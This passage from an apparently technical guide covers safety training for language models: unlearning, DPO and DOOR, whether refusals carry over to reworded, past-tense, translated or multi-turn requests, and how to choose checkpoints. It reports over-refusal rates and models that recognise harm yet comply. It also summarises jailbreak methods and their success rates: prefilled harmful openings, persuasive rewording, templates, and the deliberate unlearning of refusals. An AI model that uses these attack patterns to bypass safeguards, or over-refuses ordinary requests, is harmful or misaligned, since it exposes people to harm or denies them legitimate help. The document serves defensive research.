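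The remaining failures are also consistent with this explanation. PAIR often succeeded with requests for persuasive articles. These can use many different false arguments, so there is no small set of steps to unlearn. On a second benchmark, the unlearned Llama model also failed on subtle harms, such as biased sorting of job profiles, and on requests whose harm depends on context or policy.

After unlearning, Llama kept most of its harmless knowledge of closely related subjects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions on these subjects, such as how cash machines work, and Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them. But it refused 29.6% of the XSTest prompts, an over-refusal that testing only the related subjects would have missed. The researchers left a systematic study of lost harmless knowledge, and tests of other attacks and models, to later work.

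### DOOR and W-DOOR

Unlearning an answer from its beginning may give little protection once the answer is under way. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that DPO and NPO mainly changed a model's predictions for the first few words of an answer. Their method, DOOR, therefore trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening, and adds NPO on the complete harmful answer:

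L = −log p(r|x, h₍ₖ₎) − (2/β) log σ(−βd)

Here r is the refusal and h₍ₖ₎ is an opening of random length from the harmful answer. A training example might contain the first few words of a method for opening the lock, followed by a refusal to continue. The first term is ordinary SFT, so its push towards the refusal doesn't fade the way DPO's does. W-DOOR also weights each word of the refusal by comparing its probability under a DPO-trained model with that under the reference model. This emphasises words such as "cannot" that turn the answer towards a refusal.

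Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. The SFT model also learned to refuse after harmful openings. For Representation Rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breaker, they used a published model trained on different data.

| Method | ASR, prefilled | ASR, several turns | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
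| Original model | 54.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Representation Rerouting | 33.8 | 21.3 | 40.4 |

Most of the improvement on prefilled answers came from training the model to refuse after a harmful opening. This training alone (SFT) cut the attack success rate from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding NPO to form DOOR lowered it only to 5.5%. NPO made a larger difference on character strings optimised to defeat refusals, where the rate was 14.3% for SFT and 9.3% for DOOR.

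The results over several turns changed much less. The Llama test had 94 conversations, so the original model failed on 49, the model trained with DOOR on 46 and the model trained with W-DOOR on 42. Differences of three and seven conversations are weak evidence of any improvement. Gemma-2-2B improved more with W-DOOR, which cut its failure rate from 55.4% to 34.7%, but DOOR reduced it only to 52.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal training needed to include conversations with several turns.

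In their table, Representation Rerouting did worse than DOOR on prefilled answers but much better over several turns, contrary to their claim that the success rate of prefilled attacks reliably measures general robustness. DOOR's training examples contained harmful openings but no gradual conversations, and its large improvement was on prefilled answers, which resemble those examples. A trainer should therefore treat a low success rate for prefilled attacks as evidence about those attacks, and test attacks over several turns separately.

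### Unlearning and reworded questions

Most tests of unlearning under paraphrase check whether a forgotten fact comes back. They give direct evidence of whether unlearning erased or suppressed the fact, but only indirect evidence of whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

*TULIP* (2026) reports that the forgetting scores of NPO and SimNPO fell sharply when TOFU's questions were reworded. TULIP, which changes internal states at the layers where the model's answer becomes readable, held up much better. Its developers suggest that NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of answers to the original wording, while a change to the internal states carries over to other wordings. TULIP also held up when the model's weights were compressed to 8 bits, but it weakened at 4 bits, so a model can appear to have lost a fact until someone compresses it.

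After unlearning, the correct answer remains more probable under some rewordings of a question than others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares nine kinds of English paraphrase, two at a time on the same question, in three model families unlearned with SimNPO. Paraphrases with modal verbs such as "could" gave the correct answer the higher probability in 67.6% of their comparisons, and changes of word order did so in 41.7%. The figure for modal verbs was 77.7% before unlearning, so unlearning did not create their advantage. These rankings show which wordings a tester should include, but they don't measure how often a model gives the forgotten answer.

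Testing many wordings can also exaggerate a failure. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase, including when unrelated questions come first. This stricter rule raised measured accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten by up to 43% after unlearning. But it raised accuracy by 31% for the original Llama-3.2-3B, which had unlearned nothing, because every extra wording gives a model another chance to answer correctly. The difference between the two increases is better evidence of incomplete unlearning than the 43% alone. For questions a model should still answer, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) averages over paraphrases instead, since a rewording can prompt a different answer that is also correct.

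*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that models unlearned facts more effectively when they had learned them from several paraphrases instead of one. A trainer working on an existing chat model usually cannot control this, because the model learned most of its harmful knowledge in pretraining.

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid dependence on particular answers altogether. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the scores z that a model gives to every possible next word, before it turns them into probabilities. They combine the scores into a quantity called free energy:

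E = −T log Σ exp(z/T)

Here T is a temperature constant and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues treat low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training raises the energy on content the model should forget and keeps it low on other content. When the model is in use, a prewritten refusal replaces any answer whose energy exceeds a threshold.

On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 9.55 for erasure, against 6.63 for NPO, and it recognised all the forgotten questions before and after jailbreaks. Only one of the four parts of the erasure score measures paraphrase, so the total doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handling of reworded questions. The high fluency scores are partly due to the prewritten refusals.

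Free energy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Subtracting the same number from every word's score raises the energy by that number but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training could therefore move an answer past the threshold without changing what the model would have written. The high erasure score suggests the method did more than this, but a trainer should still test the model with the threshold switched off.

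If the only aim is refusal, the knowledge can stay in the model. *ICCU* (2026) describes a method that uses an embedding model to recognise requests and puts rules for refusing them in the prompt. The method kept refusing requests that were paraphrased or translated, while a separate classifier handled paraphrases well but did much worse on translations. The difference arose because the embedding model could already represent many languages. The refusals depend on the surrounding system, so anyone who runs the model without it won't get them.

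It is also hard to tell from the subject being unlearned how far the unlearning will spread. Zhang (2025), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, trained models on random labels to make them forget various tasks. Models trained this way to forget how to judge whether one sentence follows from another lost the ability even on new examples. But models trained on random labels for science questions still answered other science questions accurately, and began to fail at judging sentences. Even where forgetting spread to new examples, simple classifiers could still recover the right answers from the models' internal states. Training on random labels is a different method from NPO, but these results are a reason to test erasure on both new examples and unrelated tasks.

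### When refusals weaken across domains

NPO lowers the probability of whatever answers it is given to unlearn, including refusals. A developer might want a medical chatbot to give advice that a general model would decline. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether a developer can reduce refusals in one domain without affecting refusals in others. They unlearned refusals about either cybersecurity or general safety in two seven-billion-parameter models, then measured refusals in seven domains.

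The table shows refusal rates in per cent after safety refusals were unlearned. In the "with retain data" rows, training also included examples of refusals from the other domains and ordinary helpful answers.

| Model | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, unlearned | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B, with retain data | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 94.0 |
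| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unlearned | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retain data | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

Refusals about cybersecurity and bias fell sharply, although training had not targeted those domains. General ability barely changed, so the drop was not just a sign that the models had broken down. This is good evidence that refusals in different domains depend partly on the same internal features. In ordinary safety training, these shared features could help refusals spread to harms that training did not cover.

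Unlearning cybersecurity refusals cut Mistral's safety refusals from 94% to 64%, but Qwen's only from 98% to 91%, and it left refusals about bias above 94% in both models. Before unlearning, Mistral's internal representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other domains, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of safety. Overlap might therefore help a trainer predict which other refusals unlearning will weaken, although two domains are too few to establish this.

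The "safety" category was also broad, because Mushtaq and colleagues took its prompts from general collections of harmful requests. They sorted the prompts with an older GPT model, so some may have belonged in other domains. Mislabelled prompts could explain part of the fall in cybersecurity refusals, but probably not the similar fall in refusals about religious bias, which the researchers measured with a very different kind of question. Adding refusals from the affected domains to the training data reversed much of the decline, but Mistral still refused only 56.5% of the bias prompts, compared with 96.5% before unlearning.

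## Setting the strength of training

Training strength is how hard training pushes a model away from its starting point, and it depends on several settings. Stronger training usually quickly teaches a model to refuse familiar requests, but it doesn't reliably teach the model to refuse unfamiliar ones. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, stronger training reduced compliance with one kind of shifted input and slightly increased it with two others.

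### The controls

| Control | What it sets | Risk of setting it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The size of each update to the weights | The model loses other abilities |
| Epochs | The number of passes through the training data | The model fits the wording of the examples |
| β in DPO and NPO | How soon the push on an answer fades | The push stops before behaviour changes |
| Weight of the negative term | How hard training lowers harmful answers, compared with raising refusals | Gibberish or over-refusal |
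| Amount of refusal data | How many harmful requests the model sees | More updates per epoch than the trainer intended |
| Share of refusal data | How often a refusal is the right answer in training | Over-refusal |

The controls interact. Adding refusal examples without changing the number of epochs also increases the number of updates, while a larger batch (more examples per update) reduces it. A trainer who changes two controls together can't tell which one caused the result.

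The effect of β is the hardest to predict. In DPO, the gradient from a pair with margin m is scaled by βσ(−βm), which is β times the weight derived earlier.

| Margin | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.0006 |

A large β pushes harder at the start and stops sooner. Raising β could therefore strengthen a short run and weaken a long one.

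Published results differ on whether a larger or smaller β makes a model safer. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a lightweight safety patch trained with DPO to make a model's output less toxic. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the toxicity rate from about 0.24 to 0.12, but raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, from about 10.8 to 13.2. Raising β further to 0.7 made the output only slightly safer and pushed perplexity above 14. In the Safe Unlearning comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the smaller β made refusals much more resistant to jailbreaks but also increased over-refusal.

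Differences in the length of training may explain part of this conflict but probably not all of it, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each update and so cancel much of the increase in update size from a larger β. Toxicity and refusal are also different outcomes. It is better to test several values of β than to assume that a higher or lower one gives stronger training.

### An artificial language with safe and unsafe tasks

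Jain and colleagues built an artificial language in which they knew exactly which inputs were harmful. Each input contains two task symbols and a string of 15 to 25 text symbols, which stand for what the tasks apply to. A probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random, generates the text. Each task replaces every text symbol with another according to a fixed one-to-one rule, and the correct answer is the string after both replacements.

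As in ordinary language, harm depends on the combination of task and object. The grammar's branches fall into two groups. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight are safe with text from one group, but only two are safe with text from the other. An input is unsafe if both its tasks are unsafe for its text. A refusal is an answer with the "null" symbol in every position.

The model had about three million parameters. It learned the grammar and the tasks over 100,000 updates, then went through 10,000 updates of safety training by SFT, DPO or unlearning. The researchers ran each method at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. For DPO and unlearning, the rejected answer to an unsafe input was the completed task, and the rejected answer to a safe input was a refusal. Both methods therefore also trained the model not to refuse safe inputs.

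The researchers then tested each version on 1,000 samples of every kind of input, including three kinds of shift:

- Mixed tasks combine a safe task with an unsafe one, as if a user asked for the history of burglary and a way past the neighbour's lock in the same message.
- Mixed objects combine text from both groups of branches, as if the user asked how to open their own door and the neighbour's.
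- Unseen names replace one of the two task symbols with a symbol left out of safety training. The new symbol does exactly the same job as one the model did see, so the change resembles translating part of the request.

The table shows the results in per cent. "Null" is the share of answer symbols that matched a refusal. The other columns give the share that matched the completed task, so lower values there are safer.

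| Method | Learning rate | Familiar unsafe, null | Familiar unsafe, task | Mixed tasks | Mixed objects | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SFT | 10⁻⁴ | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
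| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

All six versions refused familiar unsafe inputs almost perfectly and still completed safe tasks with at least 98.6% accuracy. A test on familiar inputs would have shown no difference between them.

### How the answers were scored

The two columns for familiar unsafe inputs add up to more than 100% in every row, and to 172.8% for SFT at the lower rate. A symbol in an answer can't be both the null symbol and the correct result of a task, so the two columns can't have been measured on the same freely written answers.

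The paper defines both scores as the share of answer symbols that match a target, but doesn't state what text the model is given when it predicts each symbol. It is probably given the target's earlier symbols, as in ordinary training. If so, the null score would show how often the model continues a refusal already under way, and the task score would show how often it continues a harmful answer already under way. The task columns would then resemble a test with a prefilled answer, and may overstate how often the model would give a harmful answer from the beginning.

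The task score on familiar unsafe inputs is therefore the right baseline for the shifted ones. With DPO, the higher learning rate cut the score on mixed tasks by 24.6 points but cut the baseline by 28.9, so the extra compliance due to mixing grew from 15.4 points to 19.7. It grew from 20.0 to 22.1 for unlearning and from 19.7 to 36.5 for SFT. Stronger training made the model less willing to complete unsafe tasks in general, but there is no sign in these figures that it got better at handling mixed tasks.

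On unseen names, the score rose from 93.6% to 96.1% for DPO and from 92.3% to 98.5% for unlearning. With 1,000 samples, chance in the choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain the rise under unlearning. It could explain the smaller rise under DPO, though this is doubtful. The table gives one figure per setting, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The high scores are stronger evidence than the small increases. No version scored below 92%, so neither stronger training nor a change of method made refusals carry over to the new names.

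Scores on mixed objects also rose, by three to four points for DPO and unlearning. Both mixed tasks and mixed objects are meant to represent competing objectives. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that stronger training helps with competing objectives and hurts with mismatched generalisation.

### Changes inside the model

Jain and colleagues also examined the model's activations. For each layer they averaged the activations on safe inputs to get a centre μₛ, and those on unsafe inputs to get a centre μᵤ. For an input x with activations a(x), they computed

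τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μᵤ‖ − ‖a(x) − μₛ‖

This measure is positive when the input is closer to the safe centre and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The gap between the clusters was larger for DPO and unlearning than for SFT, and larger for DPO at the higher learning rate. The unsafe cluster also became narrower. After DPO at the higher rate, one direction accounted for 62% of its spread, measured by singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

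To find the cause, the researchers subtracted the weights before safety training from those after it. In the MLP layers, this weight change, ΔW, moved activations mostly in directions that the original layer did not use, which set the affected inputs apart from the rest. It also acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones.

The weight change, ΔW, therefore acts mainly on inputs that the model represents as unsafe, and more strength increases its effect on those inputs. But shifted inputs that got past the refusal had activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had similarly little effect on them.

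This account explains why strengthening refusals doesn't necessarily make them cover more requests. The last part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers analysed only successful attacks. A model that completes an unsafe task has probably processed the input much as it processes safe ones, so some similarity is unsurprising. The account doesn't explain why compliance with unseen names rose. Training may have pushed the model to complete any task it didn't recognise as unsafe, and stronger training may have increased that tendency, but no experiment tested this.

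Small changes to an unsafe input also had less effect on the output after training, particularly with DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues expect this to make attacks harder to find. The smaller effect may be largely due to every unsafe input having the same answer in training.

Similar clusters appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not in the corresponding pretrained models. Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The comparison also did not vary training strength.

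A language model can refuse harmful prompts reliably even if its internal state only partly matches the one an ordinary harmful prompt produces. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) reports DPO training on prompts that hide one harmful question among several harmless ones. On a scale where 0 matches an ordinary harmless prompt and 1 an ordinary harmful one, the model's internal refusal score for these prompts rose from 0.147 to only 0.404, but the attack success rate on prompts with 12 questions fell to zero, even when the harmless questions came from categories absent from training. Measuring the internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts may help a trainer understand a failure, but it can't replace testing the model's answers.

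### Extending the weight change

Jain and colleagues also varied strength without further training. They set the weights to

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ is the weights before safety training. The original model corresponds to α = 0 and the trained one to α = 1. Values above 1 continue in the same direction, and the researchers went as far as 1.5.

Going beyond 1 made the SFT model more resistant to the shifted inputs, with little loss on safe ones. The DPO and unlearned models did not improve in this way. Gradually moving the SFT model's weights towards those of the unlearned model also lowered attack success, which suggests that SFT had moved the model in a useful direction but not far enough.

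Extending the weight change is very easy to try, since it needs only two saved sets of weights. The evidence that it helps comes from the artificial language. On Llama-2, the researchers showed that a larger α separated the clusters further, but not that the model refused more reworded requests. A trainer who tries it should repeat the tests of harmless requests and general ability for each value of α, since each value produces a new model.

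### Whether the learning rate caused the differences

Jain and colleagues chose a new weight for the negative term at each learning rate, looking for values that gave close to 100% accuracy on both safe and unsafe familiar inputs. Comparing the two learning rates therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

| Method | Negative weight at 10⁻⁵ | Negative weight at 10⁻⁴ | Change in rate × weight |
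|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| DPO | 0.002 | 0.01 | 50 times |

Because the researchers used Adam, the last column is only a rough guide to how much harder each step pushed against the rejected answer.

SFT has no negative term, so only its results isolate the effect of the learning rate. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut SFT's score on mixed tasks by 4.4 points and left its scores on the other two shifts at 100%. Much of the larger change under DPO and unlearning may therefore come from the negative term, or from its combination with the higher learning rate. An experiment that varied the learning rate while keeping the negative term's weight fixed would settle this.

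Their version of DPO also gives the preferred answer more weight than the rejected one, while ordinary DPO weights them equally. The preferred answer had a weight of 0.1, 10 or 50 times that of the rejected answer. With so little weight on the rejected answer, training rewards a model less for lowering the probability of both answers, the failure that Razin and colleagues found in ordinary DPO.

The model's small size also limits the result, since Llama-3-8B has more than 2,000 times as many parameters. A large model often represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways, but training may not have led the small model to represent two names for one task alike. The unseen names may therefore be a harder shift than translation into a language a chat model knows well. The experiment shows that training strength and robustness do not always increase together, but it doesn't show how often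 they diverge in a current chat model.

### Evidence from language models

Zhao and colleagues, who developed DOOR, tracked Gemma-2-2B over ten epochs of training. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a β of 0.5, and weighted the safety loss at 0.2 and the loss on ordinary helpful answers at 0.8. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first epoch, which was a few hundred updates at a batch size of two. General ability usually fell in that epoch and then recovered. Most methods reached their best balance within three epochs. After that, robustness improved little, and DPO lost more general ability than the other methods.

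The table shows the models' results after training, in per cent. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Gemma-2-2B | ASR, prefilled | HellaSwag accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.6 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| SFT | 1.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 0.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

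Over-refusal did not rise steadily with more training, and some of the best combinations of low over-refusal and low attack success came at the end of training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra training can help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because DPO and W-DOOR ended with slightly more over-refusal than the original model. The result also depends on the large weight they gave to helpful answers.

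These curves measure robustness by the success rate of prefilled attacks. Refusal rates for past-tense or translated requests might peak earlier or later. The curves therefore support taking several checkpoints during the first epoch, but they don't show that one epoch is enough for every distribution shift.

The right number of epochs also depends on the method. In *Safety in Batches?*, SFT took six epochs to converge on Llama-3.1-8B and DPO took two. On Phi-4-14B, SFT took four and DPO took one. If two methods are compared after the same number of epochs, one may therefore have been trained for the right length of time and the other for too little or too long.

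In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed TARS, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about safety. They started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used three learning rates for supervised fine-tuning during development.

| Use of SFT | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Light preparation for reinforcement learning | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |
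| Heavy preparation for reinforcement learning | 10⁻⁴ | 6 |
| SFT alone after light preparation, main comparison | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| SFT alone, with the best 8 of 16 answers | 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| SFT alone, with the preparation prompts | 10⁻⁴ | 6 |

Reinforcement learning produced a narrower and worse range of trade-offs between safety and over-refusal when it followed heavy preparation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's answers becoming less varied, which left fewer kinds of answer to reinforce. In their runs with SFT alone, the learning rate mattered more than better examples or extra compute, but no setting made the model highly resistant to attacks.

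Only the runs with the best 8 of 16 answers changed the learning rate alone. Heavy preparation changed both the rate and the number of epochs, so either could have caused the damage. The runs with SFT alone used the two higher rates, so SFT might have done better at the lower rate that worked for preparation. Kim and colleagues tested optimised and persuasive attacks rather than ordinary rewording.

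The same study varied the share of harmful prompts in a set of about 2,000 training prompts from 10% to 90%. With reinforcement learning, a larger share made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. With SFT and DPO, the share made little difference. In an early run on harmful prompts alone, the model learned to refuse even a question about how to shoot a goal in football. Because the total was fixed, adding harmful prompts meant removing harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

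A learning rate from one paper is a poor guide for a different setup, because its effect also depends on batch size, the number of updates and whether training changes all the weights or only a small add-on. Kim and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for their DPO comparison, Zhao and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, and Liu and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷. The highest is 600 times the lowest.

Liu and colleagues found that plain DPO on Llama-3.2-3B got worse as they increased the batch size. They suspect that larger batches contain more conflicting pairs. Larger batches also mean fewer updates over one epoch, and so weaker training if the learning rate stays the same. That could be a simpler explanation, but it would not explain why their own method, CompassDPO, seemed to benefit from larger batches.

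The strength of later training can also matter, even when that training isn't about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured how far refusal rates fell when a model that had learned to refuse through SFT was then trained with DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. The rate fell by 1.6 percentage points on AdvBench, 10.2 on BeaverTails and 15.5 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so a trainer who checked only AdvBench would have missed most of the loss. Refusal rates fell less on all three for a second version of the model, whose pretraining had ended with safety-related text. In a rerun with a lower DPO learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the two versions ended with similar refusal rates.

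### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers cannot choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) by training metrics alone. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes DPO on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, using pairs that each contained a refusal and a harmful answer the model had given. The model reached a margin of 1.0 in training and ranked nearly every pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With so few requests, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%.

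The size of the margin may explain this. Training logs usually report a margin that already includes β. If this one does, then with β at 0.1 it corresponds to a change of 10 in relative log-probability. As with NPO, a change of that size may barely affect any single word of a long answer. Liu and colleagues found a different warning sign when they ran plain DPO on Pythia-2.8B for three epochs. The model's margin and accuracy on validation pairs stopped improving or got worse.

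The choice should therefore depend on answers the model writes freely to requests it has not trained on:

1. Divide the held-out kinds of shift into two groups before training. Use one group to choose the checkpoint and keep the other for the final test.
2. Set limits on over-refusal and on loss of general ability in advance.
3. Start with a few learning rates about three times apart, keeping β, the loss weights and the data fixed. Then vary the other controls one at a time.
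4. Save several checkpoints during the first epoch and one after each later epoch. Test the starting model too.
5. At each checkpoint, measure the ASR on direct requests and on every shift in the first group, along with general ability and over-refusal on matching harmless requests. Record the log-probability of the refusals separately from the margin.
6. Discard the checkpoints that exceed the limits. Among the rest, find the lowest ASR on the worst shift, and take the earliest checkpoint that the test cannot distinguish from it.
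7. Repeat the run with other random seeds, then test the chosen setting once on the second group of shifts.

The following invented results show how the rule works. The trainer has tested 100 harmful requests in each form and set a 5% limit on over-refusal. All figures are in per cent.

| Checkpoint | ASR, direct | ASR, past tense | ASR, Korean | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of an epoch | 6 | 41 | 30 | 2 |
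| One epoch | 0 | 24 | 19 | 3 |
| Two epochs | 0 | 17 | 21 | 4 |
| Five epochs | 0 | 12 | 34 | 9 |

Results on direct requests do not distinguish the last three checkpoints. Results on past-tense requests alone would favour five epochs, but by then the model has become worse in Korean and refuses too many harmless requests. ASR on the worst shift is lowest after two epochs, at 21%. It is 24% after one epoch, and 100 requests are too few to establish that difference, so the rule selects one epoch. The trainer could reasonably choose two epochs if past-tense requests mattered much more than Korean ones to the model's users, provided the trainer had set that priority beforehand.

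The second group of shifts is necessary because choosing the best of many checkpoints favours lucky results. If 20 checkpoints all had a true ASR of 20%, and the trainer tested each on a separate set of 100 requests, the lowest measured ASR would be about 13% on average. Testing them all on the same requests reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Repeating the run with different seeds matters because a setting that works well with one seed may not work well with another. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across checkpoints and selects an operating point for each model. For the model Fanar, the selection was sensitive to the threshold across seeds. If the chosen checkpoint changes between seeds, the trainer should prefer a setting that stays within the limits in every run.

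## Finding out why a refusal did not carry over

Suppose a model refuses the direct question about the neighbour's lock but explains a method when the user asks in the past tense. The model may have failed to recognise the reworded question as harmful, recognised the harm and answered anyway, or begun to refuse and then complied. These failures need different fixes, so a trainer should find out which one occurred before adding more training data.

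### A diagnostic order

Some apparent failures have simpler causes. The tester should first confirm that the reworded request is still a request for a method, that a person agrees the answer contains one, and that the same version of the model refuses the direct request. If the model used to refuse the direct request and no longer does, the cause is probably later training that weakened the refusal, not the rewording.

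The tester can then separate the three failures as follows:

1. In a new conversation, show the model the reworded request and ask whether answering it could help someone cause harm. If the model says no, it probably did not recognise the harm.
2. If it says yes, read its original answer and any written reasoning from the start. If the model goes straight to the method, perhaps with a warning, it can recognise the harm but did not refuse.
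3. If the model declines, or writes that it should decline, and then gives the method, it began to refuse and then complied.

A tester with access to the model's weights can check this diagnosis against its activations:

| Failure | At the end of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not recognised | Resembles harmless requests | No sign of refusal |
| Harm recognised, no refusal | Resembles harmful requests | No sign of refusal |
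| Refusal begun, then dropped | Resembles harmful requests | Signs of refusal appear, then fade |

Because the question in step 1 draws attention to harm, a "yes" shows only that the model can recognise the harm when asked. It may not have done so while answering. The tester should also ask the model the same question about matching harmless requests, because if it calls every question about locks dangerous, its "yes" about the burglar's question doesn't show that it recognised the harm in that one.

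*Safety for Whom?* (2026) used questions of this kind to test assistants that work from a user's first-person view. When a user asked for help secretly recording someone, a Gemini model correctly described the harm and still suggested hiding places for the camera. Qwen2.5-Omni gave a harmful answer and did not identify the harm. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests whose harm the model correctly identified and 24.4% for the rest, so the models still answered about half of the requests they had identified as harmful.

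The second figure also shows that a refusal is weak evidence that the model recognised the danger. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore grades recognition separately from refusal, and uses the term "blind refusal" for a refusal that shows no sign of understanding the danger.

Written reasoning can help with steps 2 and 3. *HarmThoughts* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that admits a request is harmful but decides to comply anyway from reasoning that argues the request is harmless. Admitting the harm is good evidence that the model recognised it. Arguing that the request is harmless could be an honest mistake or an excuse, and the text alone doesn't show which. A model's failure to mention the harm is also hard to interpret. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* labels harmful answers by whether they acknowledge the harm, but does not treat the label as a measure of what the model recognised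 internally.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the chat models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it at different points in the input. In these models, a few fixed formatting markers follow the user's request and signal that the answer should begin. Removing those markers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on the same plain harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

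The researchers then compared the activations at the last word of the request with those at the last marker. At each position and layer they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They scored a new request's activations h by

s(h) = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

where cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two sets of activations point in more similar directions. A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful average.

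These averages alone cannot separate harm from refusal, because the model refused every harmful request used to compute them. Requests that the model handled wrongly can separate the two. At the last word of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model had answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it had refused resembled those for other harmless requests. At the last marker, activations instead clustered by whether the model refused the request.

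An intervention supported this reading. The researchers asked the models whether harmless prompts could cause harm, so the correct reply was "No". Shifting the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly". Shifting them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as expected if that direction affects the wording of a refusal more than the judgement of harm.

The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the score at the last word of the request was correct. It includes only prompts to which the models gave the wrong response.

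| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an optimised character string | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Harmful, plain | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100 | 78.5 | 91.6 |

When persuasion succeeded against Llama-2, the model had usually scored the request as harmless, which points to a failure to recognise harm. When a template succeeded, Llama-2 still scored the request as harmful. The same jailbreak can work for different reasons on different models, since Qwen2 scored nearly half of the successful templates as harmless. A trainer should therefore diagnose each kind of shift on the model in question. The test did not include past-tense or translated requests, and the percentages are approximate because it used a default cut-off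 of zero.

Even when a request's harmfulness can be read from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts received harmful answers although their activations at layer 20 were on the dangerous side of a boundary.

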